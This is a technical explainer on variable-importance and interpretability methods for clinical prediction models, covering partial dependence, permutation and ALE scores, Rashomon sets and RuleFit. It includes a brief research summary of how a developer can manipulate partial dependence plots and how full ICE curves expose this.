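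Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 records in which two inputs were never both positive. A random forest fitted to these data still predicted a steep rise in the outcome across the empty region. They suggest marking each patient's actual value on the ICE curve so that readers can see how far the curve extends beyond it. In data on 332 Pima people, 109 of whom had diabetes, a forest predicted the largest increases in diabetes risk with skinfold thickness mainly for younger people. The marks showed that the forest was extrapolating to high thickness for these people.

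Bastian and Rabitz tested how correlation between inputs affects partial dependence, using a simple formula with two inputs and their product. Compared with an exact division of the output's variance, partial dependence was accurate when the correlation was below roughly 0.3. When the two inputs were identical, the shares of variance based on partial dependence added up to 133%. The 0.3 figure comes from a single formula and shouldn't serve as a general safety limit. Many intensive care measurements are much more strongly correlated than that.

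One way to avoid impossible patients is to average only over patients whose actual value is close to the chosen one, as Zien and colleagues do. The curve for lactate then also includes the effects of everything correlated with lactate. Another way is to use accumulated local effects, which add up small changes in the prediction near patients' actual values.

### Outliers, grid points and computing time

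The score gives every grid point equal weight. As R4DS's *Feature Importance* notes, if the grid consists of all the distinct values in the data, a value that occurs once counts as much as one shared by many patients. If the average predicted risk is 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% at lactate levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 1.3 points. If one patient with a lactate of 20 adds a fifth grid point, where the average prediction is 40%, the score rises to 15 points.

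Greenwell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a more robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation. In this example it is 1 point with or without the extreme patient. But a robust measure would also miss a real danger that appears only at rare, very high values, which may be what doctors want to know about. A grid of deciles seems a better compromise, since it follows the distribution of patients.

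The calculation requires one prediction per patient for every grid point. For 10,000 patients and 248 variables with ten grid points each, that is about 25 million predictions. Using every distinct value of a blood test as a grid point could require millions of predictions for that variable alone. Faster methods exist for trees. *Woodelf++* (2026) reports tests on a diabetes data set in which the best existing method took about seven times as long with 100 grid points as with ten (the time for 100 is an estimate), while the new algorithm took about the same time for both.

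Sampling error also affects the curve. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) shows that the variance from averaging over $n$ patients falls in proportion to $1/n$, and that using the training patients may add a bias that using held-out patients avoids. But averaging over more patients doesn't show whether a refitted model would have the same curve. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) refit the model repeatedly to obtain confidence intervals that include this uncertainty. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) compares the curves of many models that predict almost equally well. A shape that they all share is less likely to result from the choice of one model.

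### Deliberately flattened curves

A developer can exploit extrapolation to hide what a model does. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish real records from the unrealistic combinations of values that can be used to compute a partial dependence plot. Their manipulated model returns the original prediction when a record looks real, and otherwise returns a number chosen to give the plot the desired shape.

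Suppose the original model gives older patients higher risks and the developer wants a flat partial dependence curve for age at 10%. With everyone's age set to 80, half of the records look like real patients and have an average predicted risk of 15%. If the modified model returns 5% for the other half, the overall average is 10%. Real 80-year-olds still get their original predictions.

Xin and colleagues tried this on about 100,000 French car insurance policies and on the records of 5,855 offenders in Florida. They flattened the curves for the driver's age and the vehicle's value in the insurance data, and for age and race in the offender data, while keeping nearly all of the original predictions. Strong correlations in the insurance data made the curves easy to manipulate, but weak correlations were enough in a simulation. With six inputs and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the manipulated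 model kept 92% of the original predictions on average. Its curves largely hid the effect of one important variable and made an irrelevant one appear influential.

The same trick would push a variable's partial dependence score towards zero, since the score measures only how much the curve varies. But if few artificial records look unrealistic, flattening the curve may require impossible predictions, such as a negative risk. The trick also fails when the variable is independent of the others, and it depends on the auditor being unable to read the code. Xin and colleagues found that plotting every ICE curve exposed the manipulation, while plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles mostly did not. They advise regulators not to accept partial dependence plots as proof that a model doesn't discriminate. That advice should also apply to a hospital buying a secret model, although the demonstrations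 did not involve clinical data.

### What the score means for a clinical model

A lactate score of 6 percentage points means the average predicted risk typically differs from its mean by about that much as lactate moves across the grid. Greenwell and colleagues recommend studying the curves alongside the score because the score doesn't show the shape of the effect. The curve can still hide an effect that is large for a few patients. If a high potassium level added 50 points of risk for the 2% of patients with kidney failure and none for anyone else, the average would rise by only one point.

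A rising curve for the dose of norepinephrine would not be evidence of harm, just as a high rank would not be. Xin and colleagues note that a partial dependence curve can be interpreted causally only under strict conditions. The other inputs would have to account for everything that influences both the dose and the outcome, and none of them could be a consequence of the dose.

The calculation's largest omission is whether the patients died. It uses only their inputs and the model's predictions, so a hospital can compute the scores for current patients before their outcomes are known. But the scores can't be used to detect a bad model, because a flexible model trained on randomly shuffled outcomes would still produce a ranking of variables. Calibration errors also affect the scores. On the American records where SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, halving every predicted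 risk would halve every variable's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

Greenwell and colleagues insist that the model must be well tuned before computing the score. Even then, a variable can change predictions a great deal without making them more accurate. A hospital deciding whether to stop measuring lactate needs to know how much accuracy the model would lose, and the partial dependence score doesn't measure that.

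## Importance measured by shuffling or removing a variable

A hospital that wants to stop measuring lactate can estimate the effect on its model's accuracy by making lactate useless to the model and checking how much the error rises on patients whose outcomes are known. The three common ways to do this can give very different answers when lactate is correlated with other variables, and researchers disagree about which answer is right.

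### Shuffling, restricted shuffling and refitting

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one variable's values among patients. For lactate, the steps are:

1. Compute the model's error, preferably on patients left out of training.
2. Shuffle the lactate column, so that each patient gets someone else's lactate but keeps their own values for everything else.
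3. Run the same model on the shuffled records and subtract the original error from the new one.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results.

In symbols, if patient $i$ receives the value of variable $j$ from patient $\pi(i)$, the score is

$$\text{permutation}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, \hat f(x_{\pi(i),j},\, x_{i,-j})\big) - L\big(y_i, \hat f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ measures the error of one prediction, for example its squared distance from the outcome $y_i$. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two errors instead of subtracting them and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling does no damage, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the error.

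Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula but swaps lactate only between patients who are alike on the other variables. Exact matches are rare when each record has 100 variables, so Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting each patient's lactate from the other variables, shuffling the differences between actual and predicted lactate, and adding the shuffled differences back to the predictions. This assumes the differences have the same distribution for every kind of patient.

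The third method, leave-one-covariate-out, trains a second model $\hat f_{-j}$ without the variable and compares the two models:

$$\text{refit}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, \hat f_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\big) - L\big(y_i, \hat f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Shuffling needs no new training, whereas refitting needs a new model for every variable. For the Mannheim model, that would mean 248 of them.

### Two overlapping kidney tests

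Blood levels of creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose a correct linear model predicts a severity score from the two levels, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both coefficients are 1, and the levels have a correlation of 0.9. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any linear model of this form.

Shuffling creatinine changes each prediction by the difference between two unrelated creatinine values. Each value has a variance of 1, so the mean squared error rises by 2.

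Restricted shuffling raises the error less. The best guess of a patient's creatinine is 0.9 times their urea, which leaves an unpredictable part with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Restricted shuffling moves only this part between patients, so the error rises by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38.

If the analyst refits the model without creatinine, urea's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.9 because urea stands in for both tests. The new model misses only the part of creatinine that urea can't predict, so the error rises by 0.19.

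| Method | Creatinine alone | Both tests together |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 7.6 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| Refitting without the variable | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The score of 2 describes what would happen if a laboratory mixed up creatinine results among patients and the hospital kept using the model. The score of 0.38 measures how much the existing model uses information that creatinine alone provides. The score of 0.19 applies to a hospital that plans to stop ordering creatinine and retrain the model. If the hospital instead kept the old model and entered the average creatinine for every patient, the error would rise by 1, more than five times as much.

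In the last column, dropping both tests reduces the model's performance 20 times as much as dropping one, even though each test looks nearly dispensable when judged alone by refitting. An analyst who deleted every variable with a low refit score at once could therefore ruin the model. Removing variables one by one, or scoring overlapping tests as a group, is safer.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, worked out the general case for linear regression with any number of equally correlated variables:

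$$\sqrt{\text{permutation}_j} = |\beta_j|\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(x_j)} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\text{refit}_j} = |t_j|\sqrt{\frac{\text{noise variance}}{n-1}}$$

Permutation importance ranks variables in the same order as their standardised coefficients. Removing a variable and refitting the model gives the same ranking as t-statistics, but the refit score doesn't grow with the number of patients as a t-statistic does. The refit formula rests partly on a conjecture about how the remaining variables absorb the missing one's effect, but it closely matched simulations with up to 12 variables and 2,000 records. Random forests followed the same trends less closely.

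### Predictions for records that shuffling invents

Like partial dependence, shuffling can force a model to extrapolate to patients who could not exist. In the kidney example, the gap between the two rescaled tests has a standard deviation of 0.45 among real patients and 1.41 after shuffling.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argued against shuffling for this reason. Their test case has ten variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

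$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

The first five variables have the same coefficient, so a score that reflects coefficients should rate them equally. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated. As their correlation increased, machine learning models tended to give them higher permutation importance, even though the formula stayed the same.

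When the correlation is strong, the training data contain almost no records with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, but shuffling produces many. A linear model extends its straight line into this empty region, which happens to be correct here. A forest's predictions there depend on which of the two variables its trees split on. Another cause, according to Bladen and colleagues, is that a tree splits on one variable at a time, so an early split on $x_1$ also captures much of the effect of $x_2$, and shuffling $x_1$ then disrupts both.

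*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a correlation of 0.9 and 2,000 records, averaging over 50 runs. With ordinary shuffling, a linear model and a neural network gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores close to 0.167, the correct value for uncorrelated variables, while the forest gave them higher scores.

They then tried a restricted shuffle. It converts each variable's ranks to values on a bell curve and predicts the variable from the others on that scale. It then shuffles the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the results to the original scale. The conversion keeps every new value within the range of the real data. If a bell-curve model describes how the variables depend on one another, the shuffled records follow the same distribution as the real ones. With this method, the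 linear model and the network gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores close to 0.033. The forest's scores varied more.

The effect was far larger on a standard data set of 506 housing districts in Boston. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between every pair of variables, and it explained about 92% of the variation in house values on test data. Ordinary shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large lots first, with a score of about 220. That can't be a sensible measure of lost accuracy, because guessing the average value for every district would give an error of only about 84. Restricted shuffling cut this score to 0.72 and the score for crime rate from about 95 to 0.65, and property tax and access to highways became the top two variables. SHAP, which also relies on predictions for mixed records, produced absurd values for the same regression.

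A neural network's score for highway access was about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with restricted shuffling, but the random forest's scores changed little. One likely reason is that a forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value outside their range, whereas multiplied terms in a regression can grow without limit. But the forest was the model for which shuffling gave a misleading ranking in the ten-variable test, so bounded predictions don't guarantee a correct ranking.

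Restricted shuffling methods can disagree widely. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of a variable that keep its correlations with the others. The zoning variable still scored 54 with knockoffs, about 75 times its score under the other restricted method. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, so at least one must have been badly wrong on these data. An analyst who reports a conditional score should therefore name the method and check that the model's predictions on the altered records look plausible.

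### The dispute over correlated variables

Extrapolation did not harm the linear model in the ten-variable test, but the model's two importance scores for $x_1$ still differed by a factor of five. The remaining difference reflects a disagreement about what importance should mean.

Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.033 as the ground truth when the correlation is 0.9. By that standard, $x_1$ matters less than $x_7$, which scores about 0.04 even though its coefficient is half as large. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, call this underestimation and consider it as serious a fault as extrapolation. A one-unit rise in $x_1$ raises the prediction by one unit, however strongly $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$. Yet as the correlation approaches 1, the conditional scores of both variables fall to zero, and a third variable with a tiny coefficient can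 rank first.

Zhu and Apley add that a correlation in the training data may not last. Stomach bleeding, for example, raises urea much more than creatinine. A hospital checking the safety of a model in use would want to know that these patients' urea results strongly affect its predictions, but a conditional score might suggest that the model hardly depends on urea.

The opposite argument is equally strong when a hospital is deciding what to measure. If urea is already in the record and testing creatinine costs money, creatinine's coefficient is a poor guide to what the extra test is worth. Its low conditional score is close to what the hospital wants to know, and the score from refitting the model without creatinine is closer still. Neither side has found an error in the other's calculations, so what counts as "ground truth" or "underestimation" depends on which question is being asked.

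### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley propose a score that reflects a variable's full effect, as permutation importance does, without asking for predictions far from the data. It builds on the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve, which an analyst computes for lactate as follows:

1. Divide the patients into intervals by lactate, with about the same number in each.
2. For each patient, predict the risk with lactate at the lower edge of their interval and again at the upper edge, leaving everything else unchanged. The difference is the patient's local effect.
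3. Average the local effects within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

The height of the curve at lactate level $x$, before centring, is

$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{interval } k}\Big[\hat f(z_k,\, x_{i,-j}) - \hat f(z_{k-1},\, x_{i,-j})\Big]$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of patients in it, and $k(x)$ is the interval containing $x$. No patient's lactate moves further than the edge of their own interval, so the altered records stay close to real ones. The variance of the curve across patients measures lactate's main effect. In the kidney example, creatinine scores 1 whatever its correlation with urea.

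Averaging can hide opposite effects, as in partial dependence. Zhu and Apley therefore keep the individual local effects and join one from each interval into a path. If lactate raises the predicted risk for older patients and lowers it for younger ones, a path through the older patients rises and a path through the younger ones falls. The variance across all paths and patients measures lactate's total effect, including interactions.

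The result depends on how the analyst joins the local effects across intervals. One version joins the smallest local effect from each interval into one path, the second smallest into another, and so on. This exaggerates importance in jagged models such as forests, because random bumps of the same sign end up on the same path. The preferred version joins local effects from patients who are similar on the variables that seem to interact with lactate, so random bumps tend to cancel. In both versions, the total effect equals the main effect only if the variable has no interactions.

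Zhu and Apley tested the scores on 10,000 simulated records with four variables. By design, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact and should score equally, $x_3$ should score less, and $x_4$ should score zero. The correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ was 0.9. A neural network and a random forest each explained about 97% of the variation. The table gives the square roots of the scores.

| Variable | Permutation, network | Permutation, forest | ALE paths, network | ALE paths, forest |
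|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| $x_2$ | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| $x_3$ | 1.58 | 2.01 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| $x_4$ | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Permutation importance ranked the variables correctly for the network but wrongly put $x_3$ above $x_2$ for the forest. The ALE path scores had the right pattern for both. Zhu and Apley also fitted 100 neural networks in a simulation with only 200 records and two nearly identical variables of similar importance. The gap between the two variables' scores averaged 0.14 with permutation and 0.05 with ALE paths. In the worst case, permutation gave one variable 0.20 and the other 0.93.

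These simulations show that the path scores are more stable when a model extrapolates badly. They can't establish the right score for a correlated variable, because Zhu and Apley chose the target. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two simpler ALE-based scores on the ten-variable test. One was far from their ground truth. The other scored the first five variables equally, regardless of correlation, which also contradicts that ground truth but is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard.

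The gap between a variable's main and total effects shows how much it interacts with other variables. In a model of hourly bicycle hire in Washington, whether it was a working day had a main effect of only 0.09 but a total effect of 0.56. It interacted with the hour, because the rush-hour peaks disappeared on days off. The calculation took about three seconds per variable, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for 50 shuffles.

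Like partial dependence scores, however, ALE scores ignore the patients' outcomes and so can't measure lost accuracy.

### Variables that help without predicting anything

Creatinine also depends on muscle mass, since muscular people have higher levels even with healthy kidneys. Suppose that muscle mass has no relation to kidney damage, and that

$$\text{creatinine} = \text{kidney damage} + \text{muscle mass}$$

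with each term on the right having a variance of 1. Muscle mass on its own says nothing about kidney damage. But a model that subtracts it from creatinine recovers kidney damage perfectly, while the best model using creatinine alone has an error of 0.5. Statisticians call a variable like muscle mass a suppressor, because it removes unwanted variation from another variable.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived how various methods behave in a similar two-variable problem. Permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. In the muscle example, the suppressor's permutation importance is 2 and its refit score is 0.5. A suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative variable, so looking only at the top-ranked variables does not rule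 out suppressors. Zien and colleagues' measure gave the suppressor a score of zero because the average prediction is the same at every value of the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues count a variable as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, so they regard the nonzero scores as errors. That definition suits a researcher looking for signs of disease, but it would mislead a hospital choosing what to record, because dropping muscle mass would raise the error from zero to 0.5. The main danger is that a doctor who sees muscle mass near the top of a list may conclude that muscular patients have worse kidneys. The problem Wilming and colleagues study is linear and has only two inputs, and they expect real suppressors to have at least some association with the outcome.

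### Equally accurate models that rely on different variables

All of these scores describe one fitted model, and another model might predict just as well in a different way. Suppose random noise in the kidney example gives the best model an error of 2. A model that ignores urea and doubles creatinine's coefficient has an error of 2.2, and so does a model that ignores creatinine and doubles urea's. Shuffling creatinine raises the error of the model that ignores urea by 7.6 and doesn't change the error of the model that ignores creatinine. Which of these two models is chosen could depend on a few patients or a software setting.

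Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models of a chosen type whose error is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model. Model class reliance is the range of model reliance within the set:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in \text{set}} \text{reliance}_j(f),\ \max_{f \in \text{set}} \text{reliance}_j(f)\Big]$$

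A low maximum means that no accurate model of that type relies much on the variable, while a minimum well above 1 means that every such model relies on it. In the kidney example, creatinine's range starts at 1 because a model can be almost as accurate without it.

Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending with a secret formula. They fitted flexible regression models to predict the COMPAS scores of defendants in Florida, allowing an error about 10% above that of their reference model, and evaluated them on 2,873 defendants left out of training. Among models within that limit, shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56, while shuffling age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. Every accurate model in the class therefore depended substantially on the last three variables.

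These ranges apply to COMPAS itself only if some model in the class relies on the variables, or on unrecorded stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does, and outsiders can't check whether one does. The ranges are also hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues showed how to compute them for linear models and some flexible regressions, but not for neural networks.

Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea for clinical models in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*. Their method, ShapleyVIC, randomly generates about 350 logistic regressions whose error is within 5% of the best model's. It scores each variable in each model by how much the variable reduces the error, averaged over different combinations of the other variables. It then pools each variable's scores across the models, as a meta-analysis pools trials, and gives a 95% prediction interval for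 the variable's score in a new model that is nearly as good as the best. A variable counts as significant only if the whole interval is above zero.

In the preprint *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021), Ning and colleagues first applied the method to reoffending data. SHAP ranked race second of six variables in the best model, but their analysis of the wider set of models reproduced an earlier finding that the best model alone overstates the importance of race. They also predicted deaths from hospital records. Two-thirds of the 21 variables in that model had p-values below 0.001 and many were strongly correlated, so the best model alone gave no clear ranking.

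The method can also reduce the number of variables a model needs. *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* used it to build a score for death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. The score used six of 41 candidate variables and performed about as well as a 16-variable score based on a random forest's ranking. In *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction*, ShapleyVIC gave broadly the same findings in subsamples of 2,500 and 500 patients. Race had no significant importance, so the final model excluded it, whereas conventional stepwise selection had kept it. However, a non-significant importance score is weaker evidence that a variable is unimportant than a narrow interval around zero, and other variables may still carry the same information as race.

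ShapleyVIC makes a questionable adjustment for correlated variables. When correlation more than doubles the variance of a variable's coefficient, the method drops the minus sign from any negative score. This adjustment rests on Ning and colleagues' hypothesis that large negative scores are artefacts of correlation. It can only raise scores, so it makes correlated variables more likely to appear significant. Both kidney tests would qualify for the adjustment, since a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by about five.

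### Reporting uncertainty in a ranking

The uncertainty from the shuffling itself is the easiest to reduce. Zhu and Apley note that two popular software packages shuffle each variable only five times by default, although the usual recommendation is at least 30. More shuffles make the average steadier, but they don't show whether another group of patients would give the same ranking.

An analyst can measure the uncertainty in importance scores by drawing patients at random with replacement, recomputing the scores, and repeating this several hundred times. If the model stays fixed, the spread shows how precisely the scores are estimated from the test patients. Refitting the model each time also shows how much the ranking depends on the training patients. A results table could then report that lactate ranked first or second in 95% of refits and creatinine anywhere from third to eleventh, instead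 of only listing creatinine as fifth.

Variables with overlapping scores should share a rank unless a direct comparison separates them. ShapleyVIC compares every pair of variables within each model and ranks a variable by how many others have significantly lower scores. The test assumes that the two scores are independent, which is doubtful for blood tests that carry similar information. Resampling avoids that assumption if the analyst records the difference between the two scores in each resample.

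Refitting one type of model can still give false confidence. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes with curved effects, fitted straight-line models, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true reliance. Ordinary resampling intervals began to miss the true value too often at moderate curvature, while intervals based on model class reliance still contained it often enough. The intervals based on model class reliance were typically two to four times as wide, and both kinds missed too often when the curvature was strong. Larger samples generally made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

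## How RuleFit builds a model out of rules

Jerome Friedman, who also devised the test problem for importance scores, and his fellow Stanford statistician Bogdan Popescu invented RuleFit, the main example of a rule ensemble. RuleFit, described in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), grows hundreds of small decision trees, turns their branches into rules, and uses the lasso to give each rule a weight. The final model doesn't use the trees' own predictions.

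### An invented model for intensive care

Here is an invented example of a RuleFit model, which predicts the probability $p$ that an intensive care patient will die:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.0 + 1.2\,r_1 + 0.8\,r_2 - 0.6\,r_3 + 0.3 \times \text{lactate}$$

Each rule $r$ equals 1 for a patient who meets all its conditions and 0 for everyone else. The table shows how RuleFit calculates the prediction for a patient aged 76 with a lactate of 5 and normal blood pressure and urine output.

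| Term | Weight | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | | −3.0 |
| $r_1$: lactate above 4 and age 70 or over | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| $r_2$: systolic pressure below 90 and low urine output | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $r_3$: age below 50 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Lactate | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Total (log-odds) | | | −0.3 |

Log-odds of −0.3 correspond to a risk of $1/(1+e^{0.3})$, or about 43%.

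The first rule multiplies the odds of death by 3.3, but only for patients who meet both conditions. At age 69, the same patient would have an 18% risk of death. The rule captures an interaction between lactate and age, which the analyst would have to suspect and add by hand in an ordinary logistic regression.

Rules also make predictions jump at their cut-offs. The 76-year-old's predicted risk would be 14% with a lactate of 4.0 and 36% with a lactate of 4.1. Such a small difference in lactate wouldn't change the actual risk that much, and it could be measurement error. Real models often soften these jumps by combining similar rules with slightly different cut-offs, but the extra rules make the model longer.

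In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data*, Fokkema and Strobl (2019) used pre, a free version of RuleFit that Fokkema wrote, to predict which of 682 Dutch patients with depression would still have a depressive disorder two years later. About half did. The final model had six rules, four of them almost the same. Each of the four raised the predicted risk if a patient's symptom score was above a cut-off (between 9 and 13, depending on the rule) and the patient had had symptoms for more than a certain share of the previous four years (roughly a quarter to a third). A patient with a score of 20 and symptoms for 72% of that time met all four rules and had a predicted risk of 58%. Another, with a score of 12 and symptoms for 4% of the time, met none of them and had a predicted risk of 42%. The model is short and its rules are plausible, but it ranked patients poorly,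 with an AUC of only 0.64 in cross-validation.

### Getting rules from trees

In symbols, a rule is a product of yes-or-no conditions:

$$r(x) = \prod_j I(x_j \in s_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the range of values, or the set of categories, that the rule allows for variable $x_j$, and $I$ equals 1 if the patient's value is in $s_j$ and 0 otherwise. The product includes only the variables that the rule uses.

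Trying every possible rule would be impractical. The Mannheim model has 131 inputs on the first day. With ten cut-offs for each input and a choice of "above" or "below", there are 2,620 single conditions, about 3.4 million pairs and about 3 billion triples. Friedman and Popescu use trees instead, because fast software already exists for finding splits that separate patients with different outcomes.

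Suppose a tree first splits the patients at a lactate of 4 and then splits the high-lactate group at age 70. It gives four rules:

- lactate 4 or below
- lactate above 4
- lactate above 4 and age 70 or over
- lactate above 4 and age below 70

Every node of the tree becomes a rule except the root, which contains all the patients. A tree with $t$ end nodes has $2t-1$ nodes, so it gives $2(t-1)$ rules. This tree has three end nodes, so it gives four rules. The rule "lactate above 4" comes from a node in the middle of the tree, and keeping it lets the final model use lactate alone if age adds nothing.

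The four rules overlap. The first is the exact opposite of the second, and the last two add up to the second. The software in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) deletes duplicates and exact opposites before choosing the weights, which loses no information. Some overlap always remains, so different sets of weights can give identical predictions. Fokkema and Strobl illustrate this with a tree whose three end nodes have average outcomes of 2, 5 and 9. One version starts from 5 and has rules with weights of −3 and +4. Another starts from 2 and has rules with weights of +3 and +7. The lasso would select the first version, because the absolute values of its weights add up to 7 rather than 10.

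### Growing trees that differ from one another

The lasso can choose only from the rules that the trees supply, so the trees need to be both informative and varied. RuleFit grows them as follows:

1. Start with the same prediction for every patient, such as the average outcome.
2. Draw a random subsample of the patients, without replacement.
3. Fit a small tree to the part of the outcome that the running prediction doesn't yet explain in this subsample.
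4. Add a small fraction $\nu$ of the tree's predictions to the running prediction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are several hundred trees.

The update in step 4 is

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu f_m(x)$$

where $F_m$ is the running prediction after $m$ trees and $f_m$ is the latest tree. Friedman and Popescu set $\nu$, the shrinkage, to 0.01.

If $\nu$ were zero, no tree would depend on the earlier ones, and most would fit the same few strong effects, whereas at $\nu = 1$ each tree would fit only what all the earlier trees had missed. The boosting is weak because 0.01 is close to zero. If each tree fully captured what remained of lactate's effect, the running prediction would account for 63% of the effect after 100 trees and 96% after 333. Many early rules would therefore use lactate, and more of the later ones would use weaker variables. The choice of 0.01 is based on Friedman and Popescu's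 earlier experiments, in which small values above zero worked best.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the trees in pre fit the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted risk $p$, divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the outcome is death and the starting risk is 10% for everyone, the first tree's target is 3 for each patient who died and −0.33 for each survivor.

Each tree is grown on a different subsample of the patients, which makes the trees differ and saves computing time. By default, the subsample size is the smaller of $N/2$ and $100 + 6\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of patients. With 10,000 patients, each tree uses 700.

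The size of each tree is also random. The number of end nodes is

$$t = 2 + \lfloor\gamma\rfloor$$

where $\gamma$ comes from an exponential distribution with mean $\bar L - 2$, and the brackets mean rounding down. The analyst chooses $\bar L$, which is roughly the average number of end nodes. If $\bar L$ is 4, about 39% of the trees have two end nodes and 5% have eight or more.

Friedman and Popescu vary the size of the trees because a model can capture an interaction among three variables only if some rules have at least three conditions, and such rules need larger trees. But large trees produce mostly long rules, which describe the effect of a single variable clumsily. Mixing tree sizes produces both long and short rules. However, Fokkema and Strobl report that random tree sizes did not seem to make the final model shorter or more accurate. By default, pre limits each rule to at most three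 conditions.

The original program's trees also favour variables with many possible cut-offs, a bias that Strobl and colleagues demonstrated. A yes-or-no variable such as ventilation may therefore appear in too few candidate rules. The default trees in pre reduce this bias by choosing each splitting variable with a statistical test.

### Why the model also needs linear terms

Rules are an inefficient way to represent a steady trend. In the invented model, the linear term raises the log-odds by 2.7 as lactate goes from 1 to 10. Rules alone could only approximate this line with a staircase, which would need eight cut-offs to stay within 0.15 of the line. Many rules with similar weights are hard to read, and a small data set may not contain enough patients to estimate all the weights.

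Friedman and Popescu therefore add the original variables to the list of candidates, after two adjustments. The first is winsorising, which replaces extreme values with less extreme ones:

$$l_j(x_j) = \min\big(\delta_j^+,\ \max(\delta_j^-,\ x_j)\big)$$

The limits $\delta_j^-$ and $\delta_j^+$ are usually the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If the upper limit for lactate is 12, the linear term treats a lactate of 20 as 12 and adds 3.6 to the log-odds instead of 6. This limits the effect of typing errors and outlying results, but the linear term can't distinguish a lactate of 12 from one of 20.

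The second adjustment rescales each linear term to a standard deviation of 0.4. Without it, the lasso penalty would depend on each variable's units. A lactate value is about nine times as large in milligrams per decilitre as in millimoles per litre, so its coefficient would be a ninth as large and the penalty would barely affect it.

The figure of 0.4 gives a linear term the same chance of selection as a typical rule. A rule's support, $s$, is the share of training patients who meet its conditions, and the rule's standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. If all supports between 0 and 1 were equally common, the average standard deviation would be $\pi/8$, or 0.39. Fokkema instead takes the square root of the average variance, 1/6, which gives 0.41. After fitting, the software converts the coefficients back to the original units. If lactate has a standard deviation of 2, a coefficient of 1.5 on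 the rescaled variable becomes 0.3 per unit of lactate, as in the invented model.

Friedman and Popescu demonstrated the benefit with a formula that combines a curved effect of five inputs with straight-line effects of 30 others:

$$y = 10\prod_{j=1}^{5} e^{-2x_j^2} + \sum_{j=6}^{35} x_j + \text{noise}$$

They simulated 100 data sets from this formula, each with 10,000 records and 100 inputs, 65 of which had no effect. A model with only linear terms did poorly because it couldn't fit the curve. A model with 2,000 candidate rules did somewhat better but approximated the straight lines crudely. A model with both linear terms and rules was the most accurate.

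They built this example to favour the combination, and acknowledge that the gain is often smaller. On data sets with highly nonlinear formulas, adding linear terms made virtually no difference, and it did no harm because the lasso can drop terms that don't help. *TMVA*, the manual for a data-analysis toolkit in particle physics, describes RuleFit's excellent performance on mostly linearly correlated inputs as "somewhat artificially" achieved, because it comes from the linear terms.

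### Choosing the weights with the lasso

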